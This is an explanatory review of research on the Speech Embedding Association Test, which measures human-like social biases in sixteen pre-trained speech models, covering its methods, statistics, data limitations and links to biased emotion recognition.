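# Isaac Slaughter and Aylin Caliskan on Human-Like Biases in Pre-trained Speech Models

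## From tests of human attitudes to tests of models, 1998 to 2023

Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) introduced the Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT) in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*. The test measures social bias in the large general-purpose models on which developers build speech technology. Researchers already knew that some speech systems perform worse for some people than for others. They had compared performance by the speaker's gender, dialect, race, age, nationality and native language, mostly in transcription and in recognising who is speaking. Nearly all of that work looked at finished systems, which usually go through two stages of training, and either stage could produce the gap in performance. SpEAT was introduced to find out whether the general model is already biased before anyone adapts it to a task.

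Isaac Slaughter and Aylin Caliskan worked at the University of Washington, and Craig Greenberg and Reva Schwartz worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST supported the study through grant 60NANB23D194, but the paper carries a disclaimer that its results are not official NIST findings. Caliskan had also co-authored the word test and the image test that preceded the speech test. Both earlier tests derive from a 1998 psychology experiment.

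### Speech models, embeddings and valence

Developers pre-train a speech model on a very large body of speech, in some cases hundreds of thousands of hours. Much of this training is self-supervised, meaning that the model learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of its input. Developers then adapt the model to a particular task, such as transcription, with a much smaller labelled dataset. They can retrain the whole model with slight changes, or leave it as it is and train a second, smaller model on the numbers it produces from recordings. Researchers call the general model "upstream" and the task-specific one "downstream".

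The numbers are the embedding, the list by which a model represents an input such as a word, an image or a recording. It helps to picture the list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Inputs that the model represents as similar have arrows that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows *w* and *a*:

$$\cos(w,a)=\frac{w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$$

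Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

Valence is psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant something is. Slaughter and colleagues built their test around it because it is one of the main dimensions of emotion, it shapes how people form attitudes, and listeners can hear it in a voice. The test measures bias geometrically, by checking whether recordings of one social group lie closer to pleasant-sounding speech, relative to unpleasant-sounding speech, than recordings of another group do.

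### The Implicit Association Test

The template for this comparison is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) designed, in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, to detect attitudes that people may prefer not to express. In their first experiment, 32 psychology students sorted words with two keys. In one block of trials, flower names shared a key with pleasant words, and insect names shared the other with unpleasant words. In another block, the flowers and insects switched keys, so "wasp" and "happy" required the same key. Each sorting task is easy by itself, but people are slower with the second pairing, and the test measures this difference in speed. The effect size was 1.35 standard deviations, well above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. In a later experiment, white students, including some who described themselves as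 unprejudiced, responded faster when names typical of white Americans shared a key with pleasant words.

More than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles have used the IAT, and psychologists still disagree about what it measures. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack has been its most forceful critic. If the IAT captured a hidden attitude, distinct from what people say about themselves, its scores should agree better with other indirect tests than with questionnaires. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021), Schimmack discusses data that show the opposite, with the race IAT correlating at .24 with another indirect test and at .31 with self-ratings. He also calculates that even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of the variation in behaviour beyond what self-reports explain. In a 2020 post on the Replication Index blog, *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan,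 Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham*, he estimates that at most 20% of the variation in race IAT scores validly reflects racial attitudes.

Vianello and Bar-Anan, who collected the data that Schimmack reanalysed, defend the IAT in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* by arguing that other, theory-driven modelling choices lead to different conclusions. Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021), in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?*, defend it as one of several indirect measures of thought that unfolds without intention or control. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) defend it more modestly in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*. They prefer to use "implicit" to describe the method, which doesn't ask subjects for their opinions, rather than to mean "unconscious". They also report that scores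 from the same person on two occasions correlate at only about .50, which they consider adequate for comparing groups but not for diagnosing an individual from a single test.

The two sides still disagree. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, review several lines of support for the race IAT. *Who is who in social psychology?* (2026), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, still calls the feedback that visitors get from the public IAT website false.

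Much of this dispute matters less for tests of models, because the strongest criticisms concern what a score shows about one person, while an embedding test uses only the direction of an average across many people. The disagreement over the zero point is more relevant. Some critics hold that the neutral point of the race IAT is about half a standard deviation above zero, and that the standard scoring therefore overstates how many people prefer white faces or names. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues answer with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents that put the neutral point almost exactly at zero.

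The validation is also somewhat circular, because Morehouse and Banaji count research in computer science among the evidence that validates the IAT, while the computer scientists use IAT results to validate their own tests. Agreement between the two suggests that both reflect something real in the surrounding culture, but it can't establish whether the IAT measures a hidden attitude in an individual.

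### The word test and its effect size

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested word embeddings instead of human subjects. They used GloVe, an off-the-shelf set that represents each word by 300 numbers derived from the words near it in 840 billion words of web text. They measured association by cosine similarity instead of reaction time. The word lists came from the psychologists' studies. The paper's 2016 draft prints them, with "caress", "freedom" and "health" among the pleasant words and "abuse", "crash" and "filth" among the unpleasant ones.

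The arithmetic has two steps. Let *X* and *Y* be the embeddings of the two groups under comparison (the targets), and let *A* and *B* be the embeddings of the pleasant and the unpleasant items (the attributes). The first step gives every target item *w* its own score, its average similarity to the pleasant items minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

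The second step compares the two groups' average scores and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores together:

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the average scores of the two groups, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. By convention, *X* is the group that people tend to favour, so a positive *d* means the embeddings are biased in the same direction as people. Caliskan and colleagues also ran a permutation test to judge whether a result could be due to chance. They reshuffled the target words into two new groups of equal size and calculated how often this gave a difference as big as the real one. The 2023 speech test uses the same formulas for *s* and *d*, with recordings in place of words.

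Every human association that they tested also appeared in the word embeddings. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects (*d* = 1.50), European-American names as more pleasant than African-American ones (1.41), and male names as closer to career words, relative to family words, than female names (1.81). The embeddings reflected facts as well as prejudices. In a separate analysis, how strongly an occupation word was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States.

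Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the 1.50 for flowers with the 1.35 from the students of 1998 to conclude that the embeddings have the stronger association. The "subjects" in their test are words, so the standard deviation describes how much 50 flower and insect names differ from one another, whereas in the IAT it describes variation in people's response times.

An invented example shows how *d* behaves. Suppose that two recordings from group *X* have scores *s* of 0.04 and 0.02, and two from group *Y* have scores of 0.01 and −0.01. The averages are 0.03 and 0, so the raw difference is 0.03. The standard deviation of the four scores, in the version that divides by *n* − 1, is about 0.0208, which gives:

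$$d=\frac{0.03-0}{0.0208}\approx 1.44$$

By the usual convention that is a very large effect, but the raw difference is tiny on a scale where a single cosine can range from −1 to 1. *d* measures the gap between the two groups relative to the scatter of their scores, so multiplying all four scores by ten would make the raw difference ten times as large and leave *d* at 1.44. Because the standard deviation covers both groups together, it grows with the gap between them, and *d* can't exceed 2 for groups of equal size. A large *d* can also rest on little evidence. Four recordings can form two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even this perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six.

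Subtracting 0.1 from every score would put all four recordings closer to the unpleasant speech than to the pleasant speech, but *d* would still be 1.44. The measure is only relative, so it can't show which side of neutral either group falls on.

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) illustrate this criticism with a result from the 2017 word test in *ML-EAT*, the paper that introduced the Multilevel Embedding Association Test. Young and old people's names were both more strongly associated with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, but the association was stronger for young names. The resulting *d* of 1.21 could easily be misread as showing that old names are unpleasant. Musical instruments against weapons gave a fairly similar figure, 1.53, though few readers would expect weapons to be associated with pleasant words too. Wolfe and colleagues add that dividing by the spread can hide the size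 of the raw differences, and they recommend examining the component associations as well as the overall *d*. The speech test does not include this extra level of analysis, so a positive *d* for younger speakers would not by itself show that a model places older speakers near unpleasant-sounding speech.

### Sentences, images and speech

The word test needs one fixed list of numbers per item, but newer language models represent a word differently depending on the sentence around it, and some produce a longer output for a longer sentence. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted the test by putting each word into bland sentences, such as "This is Katie", meant to add as little meaning as possible. Where a model's outputs varied in length, they pooled them into one list of fixed size.

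The results were much less consistent than those for words. Averaged GloVe embeddings still placed European-American names closer to the pleasant words, with *d* at 0.52 in the sentence version, but *d* was 0.05 for BERT, then one of the most advanced models. Some patterns made little sense. Men's association with mathematics over the arts should resemble their association with science over the arts, but in BERT one was highly significant and the other was not significant. May and colleagues suspected that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for such models, or that their sentences were less bland than intended. They also warned that the test can detect bias but can't establish its absence. Both cautions also apply to speech.

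Because a single pixel can't stand for a concept as a word can, Steed and Caliskan (2020) compared embeddings of whole images in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. The embeddings came from two models trained without labels on 1.2 million web pictures. The last layer of one model, iGPT, specialises in predicting the next pixel, so they used the 20th of its 48 layers, near the point where the embeddings work best for recognising objects. They also needed pictures to represent words such as "pleasantness". An image search for that word mostly returns cartoons and pictures of the word itself, so they searched for concrete things that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant, such as a sunset or a morgue.

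At least one of the two models showed a significant bias in the human direction in 8 of 15 tests. Steed and Caliskan attribute the other seven results to small sets of pictures. This is plausible, but it fits the racial attitude test slightly less well, because both models leaned the opposite way from people (*d* of −0.62 and −0.57). A one-sided significance test can't detect such a reversal, though with six pictures per group the result is weak evidence in either direction. Steed and Caliskan used averages from the public IAT website as their human benchmarks and compared only the signs. That is a sensible precaution, and it also makes the zero-point dispute somewhat less important. The human average for race is 0.86 standard deviations, so moving the neutral point up by half a standard deviation would leave its sign unchanged.

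Speech recordings vary in length, as sentences do, and different layers of a speech model hold information useful for different tasks. Slaughter and colleagues averaged the embeddings over the length of a recording within each layer and then summed the layers, so that their results did not depend on choosing a single layer. They took this method from the sentence test, where May and colleagues had used it for a model named ELMo. ELMo gave May's group some of their strangest results, though nothing shows that the method caused them.

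The word test represents a social group with a name or a noun, and the image test uses a picture. Recordings add a new option, because they can represent the group through the speaker's voice alone while the words stay the same. If two people read the same paragraph aloud, any difference between the embeddings of their recordings must come from how they sound or how they were recorded.

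## The 2023 speech test and what it found in sixteen models

A speech model computes a separate embedding for each short stretch of sound, and it does so at every layer, or successive stage of processing. The largest model that Slaughter and colleagues tested has 48 layers. One recording therefore yields a grid of embeddings, with a column for each moment and a row for each layer. If two people read the same paragraph aloud, the slower reader's grid has more columns. Cosine similarity only works on two lists of equal length, so the researchers had to reduce each grid to a single list before comparing recordings.

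If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the embedding at layer $\ell$ and moment $t$, their averaging over time and summing over layers turns a recording with $T$ moments, in a model with $L$ layers, into:

$$w=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{\ell,t}$$

This *w* goes into the formulas for *s* and *d*. Averaging the layers instead of adding them would give the same results, because the two differ only by the factor *L*, which doesn't affect cosine similarity. Layers that produce larger numbers have more influence on *w*.

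For language models other than ELMo, May and colleagues used methods that take a single layer, which would discard a lot of information in speech models. Later layers of HuBERT and WavLM, two of the model families in the study, are more useful for transcription, while earlier layers also help to identify who is speaking. Developers who build on a speech model often use all its layers, so a bias in any of them could reach the finished system.

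### The models

The 16 models come from four families, chosen because they were popular or performed especially well. Three are versions of wav2vec 2.0, three of HuBERT, three of WavLM and seven of Whisper. In June 2023, seven of the ten most downloaded speech-recognition models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were based on wav2vec 2.0.

The first three families are self-supervised. wav2vec 2.0 is trained to pick out a hidden stretch of sound from a set of decoys. For HuBERT, stretches of sound are sorted into clusters, and the model learns to predict the cluster of a hidden stretch. WavLM is trained in a similar way, with noise mixed into a fifth of the inputs. The nine models in these families learned entirely or largely from audiobooks read by LibriVox volunteers, although two versions of WavLM were also trained on 10,000 hours of podcasts, YouTube videos and audiobooks and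 24,000 hours of recordings from the European Parliament.

Whisper was trained on recordings paired with transcripts, using 680,000 hours of them for the multilingual versions. The study used the base, small and medium sizes, each in English-only and multilingual versions, and the large size, which is only multilingual. Slaughter and colleagues took embeddings from the half of Whisper that processes sound, not the half that writes text.

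### The recordings

The pleasant and unpleasant speech came from the Morgan Emotional Speech Set, 1,800 recordings by six white American actors aged 19 to 21, three women and three men. The actors read emotionally neutral sentences in a happy, sad, angry or calm voice, and ten listeners aged 19 to 28 rated how pleasant each recording sounded. Slaughter and colleagues took each actor's ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated recordings, giving 60 positive and 60 negative clips.

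Using the same actors for the pleasant and unpleasant clips was a good precaution. If a model places young speakers near the actors simply because the actors are young, their similarity to both sets of clips rises, and the two increases mostly cancel. Older actors might still have given a different result, since they may express happiness or anger differently. Slaughter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and knew of no other public collection of standard American speech with valence ratings. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) also drew its emotional speech from the Morgan set, so it depends on the same six actors.

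Four of the six comparisons used the Speech Accent Archive, in which more than 2,800 people read an identical English paragraph. In the accent comparison, the American speakers were born in the United States and the "foreign" speakers were native Korean speakers born in Korea, so it tested only Korean-accented English. Pantos and Perkins had chosen that accent for their 2012 test of human listeners because Americans find it hard to identify and so should have fewer stereotypes about it. In the age comparison, the young speakers were 18 or 19 and the old ones were 57 to 93.

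Slaughter and colleagues made 57 recordings of synthetic speech, using 19 voices at three speeds each. They chose old-fashioned Microsoft voices like those people had heard in the corresponding human test, so the result doesn't cover modern synthetic voices, which sound very different.

"Disabled" also refers narrowly to speakers with dysarthria, a condition in which muscle weakness affects speech. These recordings came from the TORGO database, which has eight speakers with dysarthria and seven without. The two groups read the same phrases, and Slaughter and colleagues matched them by gender. The database doesn't give individual ages, so they couldn't match speakers by age, but the groups' average ages are about equal.

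The race comparison was the hardest to set up because it needed two separate collections of interviews, the Buckeye Corpus for White speakers and the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) for Black speakers. Slaughter and colleagues matched the recordings by the speaker's gender and approximate age and by the interviewer's gender, and found no difference in average length between the two groups. But the speakers were talking freely, so their words differed as well as their voices. To check whether one group had talked about more pleasant things, the team ran the transcripts through five programs that rate the sentiment of text. Only one of the 16 scores differed significantly between the groups, about what chance would produce, and it favoured the group that the speech models tended not to favour.

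### Results in the sixteen models

Sixteen models and six comparisons make 96 tests. In 79 of them (82%), *d* was positive, meaning the model's bias was in the same direction as people's bias on the IAT. The human scores are averages from published IATs, some of which used pictures instead of voices, and only their direction matters here.

| Comparison (group that people favour first) | Source of recordings | Recordings per group | Average human IAT score | Models in the human direction |
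|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. and Korean accent | Speech Accent Archive | 59 | 0.32 | 15 of 16 |
| Young and old | Speech Accent Archive | 58 | 0.49 | 15 of 16 |
| Female and male | Speech Accent Archive | 60 | 0.31 | 14 of 16 |
| European-American and African-American | Buckeye Corpus, CORAAL | 60 | 0.37 | 14 of 16 |
| Without and with dysarthria | TORGO | 60 | 0.45 | 14 of 16 |
| Human and synthetic | Speech Accent Archive, Microsoft voices | 57 | 0.33 | 6 of 16 |

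The published counts for the six comparisons sum to 78, one fewer than the published total. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

If each model's direction were a coin flip, 14 or more of 16 would agree with people only about once in 500 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because the models aren't independent. Many of them were trained on the same audiobooks, and all 16 were tested on the same recordings in each comparison. If the 58 older speakers happened to sound unusually gloomy, that could affect every model's result. The agreement is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but much weaker evidence that it would appear in other recordings.

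Slaughter and colleagues also ran the one-sided significance test used in earlier embedding studies, which tests whether *d* is greater than zero. At the 0.01 level, 63 of the 96 results were significant. Because running 96 tests is likely to produce a few false positives, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. After the correction, 46 results remained significant. The correction is severe, so the other results may still reflect real biases. But the "14 of 16 models" figure counts only the direction of each result, so it includes some weak ones.

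Both figures are calculated as if each recording were separate evidence. That is doubtful for disability, because the 60 recordings of dysarthric speech came from no more than eight people, and a model could be responding to a few individual voices. The Speech Accent Archive has one recording per person, so its results for accent, age and gender come from many more speakers.

Models from the same family tended to give somewhat similar results for a given comparison. Whisper models, for example, gave similar values of *d* for race. The statistical evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.048), and no family had consistently higher or lower values across all six comparisons.

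### How stable the results are

Earlier embedding tests had used small, fixed sets of items, and nobody had measured how much the choice of items affected the results. Slaughter and colleagues estimated this by bootstrapping. They resampled their recordings 10,000 times, recalculated *d* each time and measured how much it varied. The average standard error was 0.75 with two recordings per group, 0.33 with ten and 0.12 with 60.

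If a test gives a *d* of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.74 with 60 recordings per group. With ten per group, it runs from about −0.15 to 1.15, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The image test used six pictures per group, which makes its results look fragile. But the bootstrap only resamples the existing recordings, so it can't reveal a flaw shared by the whole collection.

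As another check, Slaughter and colleagues tried 30 ways of converting a recording into one list of numbers, each pairing the average, minimum or maximum over time with one of ten ways of combining the layers. Agreement with the human direction ranged from 47% to 92%, and only one combination fell below half. Their main method gave 82%, while averaging over time and using only the middle layer gave 92%.

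Agreement was weakest when they used the first layer alone (47% to 61%, depending on the treatment of time) and tended to be higher in early to middle layers. This may mean that the bias takes shape as the model processes the sound, although the table wasn't designed to show that. It does show that testing different layers could lead to quite different conclusions.

#### Other recordings of the same groups

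Slaughter and colleagues repeated the test for four comparisons with a second set of recordings, and the average across models was similar in three of them. One of the three used UASpeech, another database of dysarthric speech. The other two used the recordings that people had heard in the original IATs on gender and on synthetic voices.

The fourth was accent. On the recordings that Pantos and Perkins had played to people, the models on average favoured the Korean-accented speaker over the American one. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that the recordings caused this result. There were only eight per group, all from one actor for each accent, and each was a word or short phrase repeated three times. This is plausible because a test with one speaker per group can't separate an accent from an individual voice. But people had shown a bias towards the American speaker on these same recordings,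 so people and models disagreed in this direct comparison.

Fewer models showed the expected biases in the British tests, which used British actors for the pleasant and unpleasant speech. On recordings from another IAT with human listeners, only 10 of 16 models favoured British over Spanish-accented speakers. For age, only 2 of 16 favoured the young. There were again few speakers, with one actress for each accent and 12 people in each age group. The "old" group also started at 38, so the two age groups were less distinct than in the American test. Slaughter and colleagues suggest these differences as possible reasons but didn't test them.

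Small samples could explain a near-even split. They could also explain why the age results for nearly all the models were opposite to the expected direction, since every model was tested on the same 24 speakers. The American and British tests used different target speakers and different emotional clips, so it's unclear which change caused the difference in results. Until someone repeats the British test with more speakers, the results apply only to American English.

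### Noise in the recordings

Matching speakers by age and gender doesn't help if one group's recordings are noisier, which is a known problem with the disability data. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, estimated how loud the speech was relative to the background noise. In TORGO, the average was 2.1 decibels for speakers without dysarthria and −4.0 for speakers with it (a negative value means the noise is stronger than the speech). In UASpeech, which supplied the second disability test, the gap was larger (3.7 against −7.6), although Slaughter and colleagues used a noise-reduced version of those recordings.

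The difference was large enough for some classifiers to identify the speaker's group from the pauses alone. One system classified 71% of TORGO speakers correctly from their speech and 100% from the pauses. The system most relevant to the 2023 test used wav2vec 2.0 embeddings without retraining the model, as SpEAT does. It was right only 58% of the time from the pauses, which Schu and colleagues take as a sign that these embeddings are less sensitive to noise. That is weak evidence, because the same system was right only 56% of the time from the speech itself. It could hardly detect dysarthria either, so its poor result on the pauses doesn't show that the embeddings ignore noise.

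The race comparison raises a similar concern about audio quality. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) describes CORAAL's audio quality as variable and notes that it has no comparable recordings of other ethnic groups. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), Chang, Chou and colleagues compared CORAAL with recordings of young white speakers made in a soundproofed booth. After they matched the recordings for age, gender and length, CORAAL scored 2.29 out of 5 on an automatic quality measure and the booth recordings scored 3.00. They didn't score the Buckeye Corpus, so the gap in the 2023 test could be smaller. Slaughter and colleagues describe both of their collections as recorded on high-quality equipment.

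Noise would only produce a positive *d* if it made a recording resemble the unpleasant clips more than the pleasant ones. That could happen, but nobody has shown that it does. A simple, direct test would be to add the same noise to one group's recordings and see whether *d* changes. For now, the results for accent, age and gender are easier to trust than those for race and disability, because the speakers in the accent, age and gender tests read the same text for the same archive.

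### Where the bias might come from

Slaughter and colleagues suggest that the models learn the bias from co-occurrence in their training data. If speakers with a certain accent or voice express pleasant emotions more often in that data, a model that learns to predict speech could come to represent the voice and the emotion as similar. They borrowed this hypothesis from work on images and didn't test it. Testing it would require labeling the training speech for both speaking style and emotion, and the available records have far less detail. For LibriVox, they found only an estimate, based on contributors' names, that 45.3% were women, and nothing on accents or other speaking styles.

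They also suggest that the results on synthetic voices were mixed because the training data may contain little or no synthetic speech, leaving the models no consistent association to learn. They didn't test this either.

The best later evidence on training data comes from models that match images with captions, not from speech models. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 embedding association tests on 131 of these models. The choice of training dataset predicted bias better than anything else they examined, while the model's architecture made little difference. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to be more biased. These results make it more plausible that the data matter for speech too, but they don't show that co-occurrence is the mechanism,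 even for images.

A simpler explanation may be that some voices share acoustic features with pleasant or unpleasant acted speech. Slow, effortful speech might resemble sad speech, for instance, whatever the training data contained. The model would still place dysarthric speakers closer to unpleasant speech, and a system built on it could still treat them unfairly, but the cause would lie partly in the sounds themselves. The 2023 experiments can't distinguish this from a learned association because they include no comparison with plain acoustic measurements of the same recordings.

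## Whether the bias passes into emotion recognition, 2023 to 2025

A bias in a general speech model matters more if it carries over to the systems developers build on it. Slaughter and colleagues tested whether this happens in speech emotion recognition, the task of predicting the emotion or degree of valence a speaker conveys in a recording. Earlier work on text had suggested that a model's bias is more likely to carry over when the downstream task involves a similar bias. SpEAT measures associations with valence, so the researchers chose a task that predicts valence.

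### The 2023 experiment

Slaughter and colleagues left the 16 pre-trained models unchanged and trained small networks on their embeddings. Each network learns a weighted average of its model's layers, so it can rely on the layers most useful for valence. It reduces the embedding of each moment to 256 numbers, averages these over the recording and combines the averages into a single predicted valence. The design comes from a public benchmark for speech models, where it sorts recordings into emotion categories. The team changed it to predict a rating instead.

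For every pre-trained model, the team trained three networks on all 1,800 recordings in the Morgan Emotional Speech Set and their valence (pleasantness) ratings. The three networks differed only in learning rate (how much each training step changes the network). They then predicted the valence of the target recordings from the SpEAT comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers divided the difference between the two groups' average predictions by the spread within the groups.

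In 66 of the 96 cases (69%), the group closer to pleasant speech upstream also got the higher predicted valence. When the researchers averaged the results over the 16 models, the upstream and downstream directions matched in five of the six comparisons, all except human against synthetic speech.

Slaughter and colleagues give two examples of how this could hurt people. A translation system that takes emotion into account might render one group's speech as angry more often than another's, and a mental health diagnostic tool might treat one group's speech as sad more often. Other researchers had suggested both uses for emotion recognition, but the experiment tested neither. Anger and sadness both have low valence, so a valence score alone can't show which of the two mistakes a system would make.

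The researchers count any difference in predicted valence as bias because they had matched the recordings. But nobody rated how pleasant the target recordings sounded. If the older readers sounded gloomier than the young ones, an accurate network would produce the same difference.

### How much the 69% shows

The upstream and downstream measurements are more alike than they first appear. In the published description, every step that the network applies to the embeddings is linear, so the whole calculation reduces to:

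$$\hat y=u\cdot\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{\ell,t}+c$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted valence, the $\alpha_\ell$ are the learned layer weights, and *u* and *c* are also learned. The SpEAT score of a recording can be rearranged into a similar form:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\left(\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}\right)$$

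Both formulas average the recording over time, combine the layers and measure how far the result points in a "pleasant" direction. SpEAT gets that direction by subtracting the average unpleasant clip from the average pleasant one, while the network learns it from the ratings. Both use recordings of the same six actors, and SpEAT's 120 valence clips are among the network's 1,800 training recordings. Given these similarities, 69% agreement is lower than one might expect.

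A case study in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows how much a shared dataset can matter. An earlier study of gender bias in language models had found a strong correlation between an upstream measure and several downstream ones, all calculated on the same dataset. The correlation almost disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the case study calculated the upstream measure on a different dataset. Nobody has repeated the 2023 speech experiment with separate emotional recordings for the upstream and downstream measures.

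There is also the question of how much agreement to expect by chance. The obvious answer is 50%, and against that baseline 66 of 96 looks impressive. But 82% of the upstream results favoured the group that people tend to favour, and if most downstream results did too, the two would often agree even if they were unrelated. Suppose that 75% of the downstream results favoured that group. The expected agreement would then be:

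$$0.82\times0.75+0.18\times0.25\approx0.66$$

That is 66%, barely below the observed 69%. The 75% is an assumption, because the paper doesn't report it. Slaughter and colleagues released the trained networks' weights with their code, so someone with the recordings could work out the real figure, but the accompanying description gives no count.

Given the published figures of 79 upstream results in the human direction and 66 agreements, between 49 and 83 of the downstream results (51% to 86%) must also have been in that direction. At the low end, chance agreement would be about 51%, and the observed 69% would be good evidence of a link. At the high end, chance agreement would be about 74%, higher than the observed rate. Chance agreement would equal the observed rate if 79% of the downstream results were in the human direction.

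As with the upstream results, the 96 cases aren't independent, because all 16 models share the same target recordings.

On average, the emotion networks gave lower valence to most of the groups that people tend to disfavour, which could harm those groups whether or not SpEAT predicts it. The networks cannot have learned all of this from the emotion labels. The six actors in the training recordings were young, white native speakers of American English, so the recordings contained no link between, for example, a Korean accent and sadness. The difference must come from the pre-trained model's embeddings, from how the target recordings sound, or from both.

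A developer can't tell from the count whether a model with a higher SpEAT score will produce a more biased emotion recogniser than one with a lower score. Finding out requires comparing models within the same type of bias.

### Emo-bias and the role of training data

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for gender in *Emo-bias*. The group, based mainly at National Taiwan University, has also applied SpEAT to compressed speech models. For *Emo-bias*, they used six datasets, four in English and two in Mandarin. On each dataset, they trained an emotion classifier for each of 15 self-supervised models and another for a baseline of plain acoustic measurements.

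Their downstream measure was a gap in accuracy, whereas the 2023 study had measured a gap in predicted valence. For each emotion, they calculated separate F1 scores for women and men. An F1 score combines the share of that emotion's recordings that the classifier detects with the share of its detections that are correct. They subtracted the men's score from the women's, then added up these gaps for the positive emotions and subtracted the gaps for the negative ones. A total above zero means the classifier is relatively better at recognising women's positive emotions and men's negative ones.

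F1 scores were slightly higher for women overall, but the gaps for single emotions could be much larger. Classifiers trained on Mandarin podcasts scored about 29 points higher for women on happiness and about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech. These patterns varied far more between datasets than between pre-trained models.

All 15 models had a positive SpEAT score for gender, from 0.29 to 1.77, meaning that women's voices lay closer to pleasant speech. The size of the score had no consistent relation to the downstream gap. The table shows how the downstream gaps correlate with the SpEAT scores, for two sets of valence clips, and with the emotion balance of the training data.

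| Emotion dataset | SpEAT and downstream gap, Morgan clips | SpEAT and downstream gap, Mandarin clips (NNIME) | Training balance and downstream gap, range over 16 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast (English podcasts) | 0.44 | −0.43 | 0.22 to 0.48 |
| BIIC-Podcast (Mandarin podcasts) | 0.06 | −0.45 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| CREMA-D (English, acted) | 0.31 | −0.37 | 0.62 to 0.96 |
| IEMOCAP (English, acted) | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.41 to 0.94 |
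| MSP-Improv (English, acted) | −0.56 | 0.02 | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| NNIME (Mandarin, acted) | 0.56 | −0.22 | 0.35 to 0.73 |

With 15 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the largest positive and largest negative correlations in the Morgan column meet that threshold. For MSP-Podcast, switching to Mandarin valence clips turns a moderate positive correlation into a moderate negative one. The SpEAT figures in the table use a plain average of the layers, but weighting them as the trained classifiers do made little difference.

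The same results show that counting matching signs can be misleading. The classifier trained on MSP-Improv had a negative valence gap for all 15 models, so a count would find complete disagreement with SpEAT. On the Mandarin datasets, a count would find nearly complete agreement, even though the pre-trained models and their SpEAT scores are the same and only the emotion data differ.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more. They compared the share of each emotion in women's and men's training recordings, and found that gaps in F1 tended to follow these differences. All 96 correlations were positive. But each correlation has few data points, because each point is an emotion, and MSP-Improv has only four.

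F1 depends on how common an emotion is, which may also explain part of the link. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of happy recordings and wrongly labels 10% of the others as happy, for both women and men. If 30% of the women's test recordings are happy and 10% of the men's are, its F1 score will be 0.65 for women and 0.48 for men. If the test recordings are as unbalanced as the training recordings, some of the gaps in *Emo-bias* could arise this way.

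Lin and colleagues offer two explanations for why their conclusion contradicts the 2023 one. The first, which they didn't test, is that the 2023 networks were trained to predict valence from only 1,800 recordings, while each of theirs was trained to classify emotions from at least 4,000. The second is that the 2023 study checked only whether the upstream and downstream biases had the same direction, while they correlated the sizes of the biases. The second explanation seems more important, because the biases can have the same direction on average even if the upstream score doesn't predict how biased an individual model is downstream.

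The choice of measure may matter as much as either explanation. A network that rated every woman's recording as slightly too pleasant would show a clear bias by the 2023 method. It would also correctly label more of the women's happy recordings but mislabel more of their other recordings as happy, so its F1 gap could favor either gender. *Emo-bias* is good evidence that SpEAT doesn't predict gender gaps in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that SpEAT predicts gaps in perceived pleasantness, and it has no bearing on race, age, accent or disability.

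### The evidence from text models

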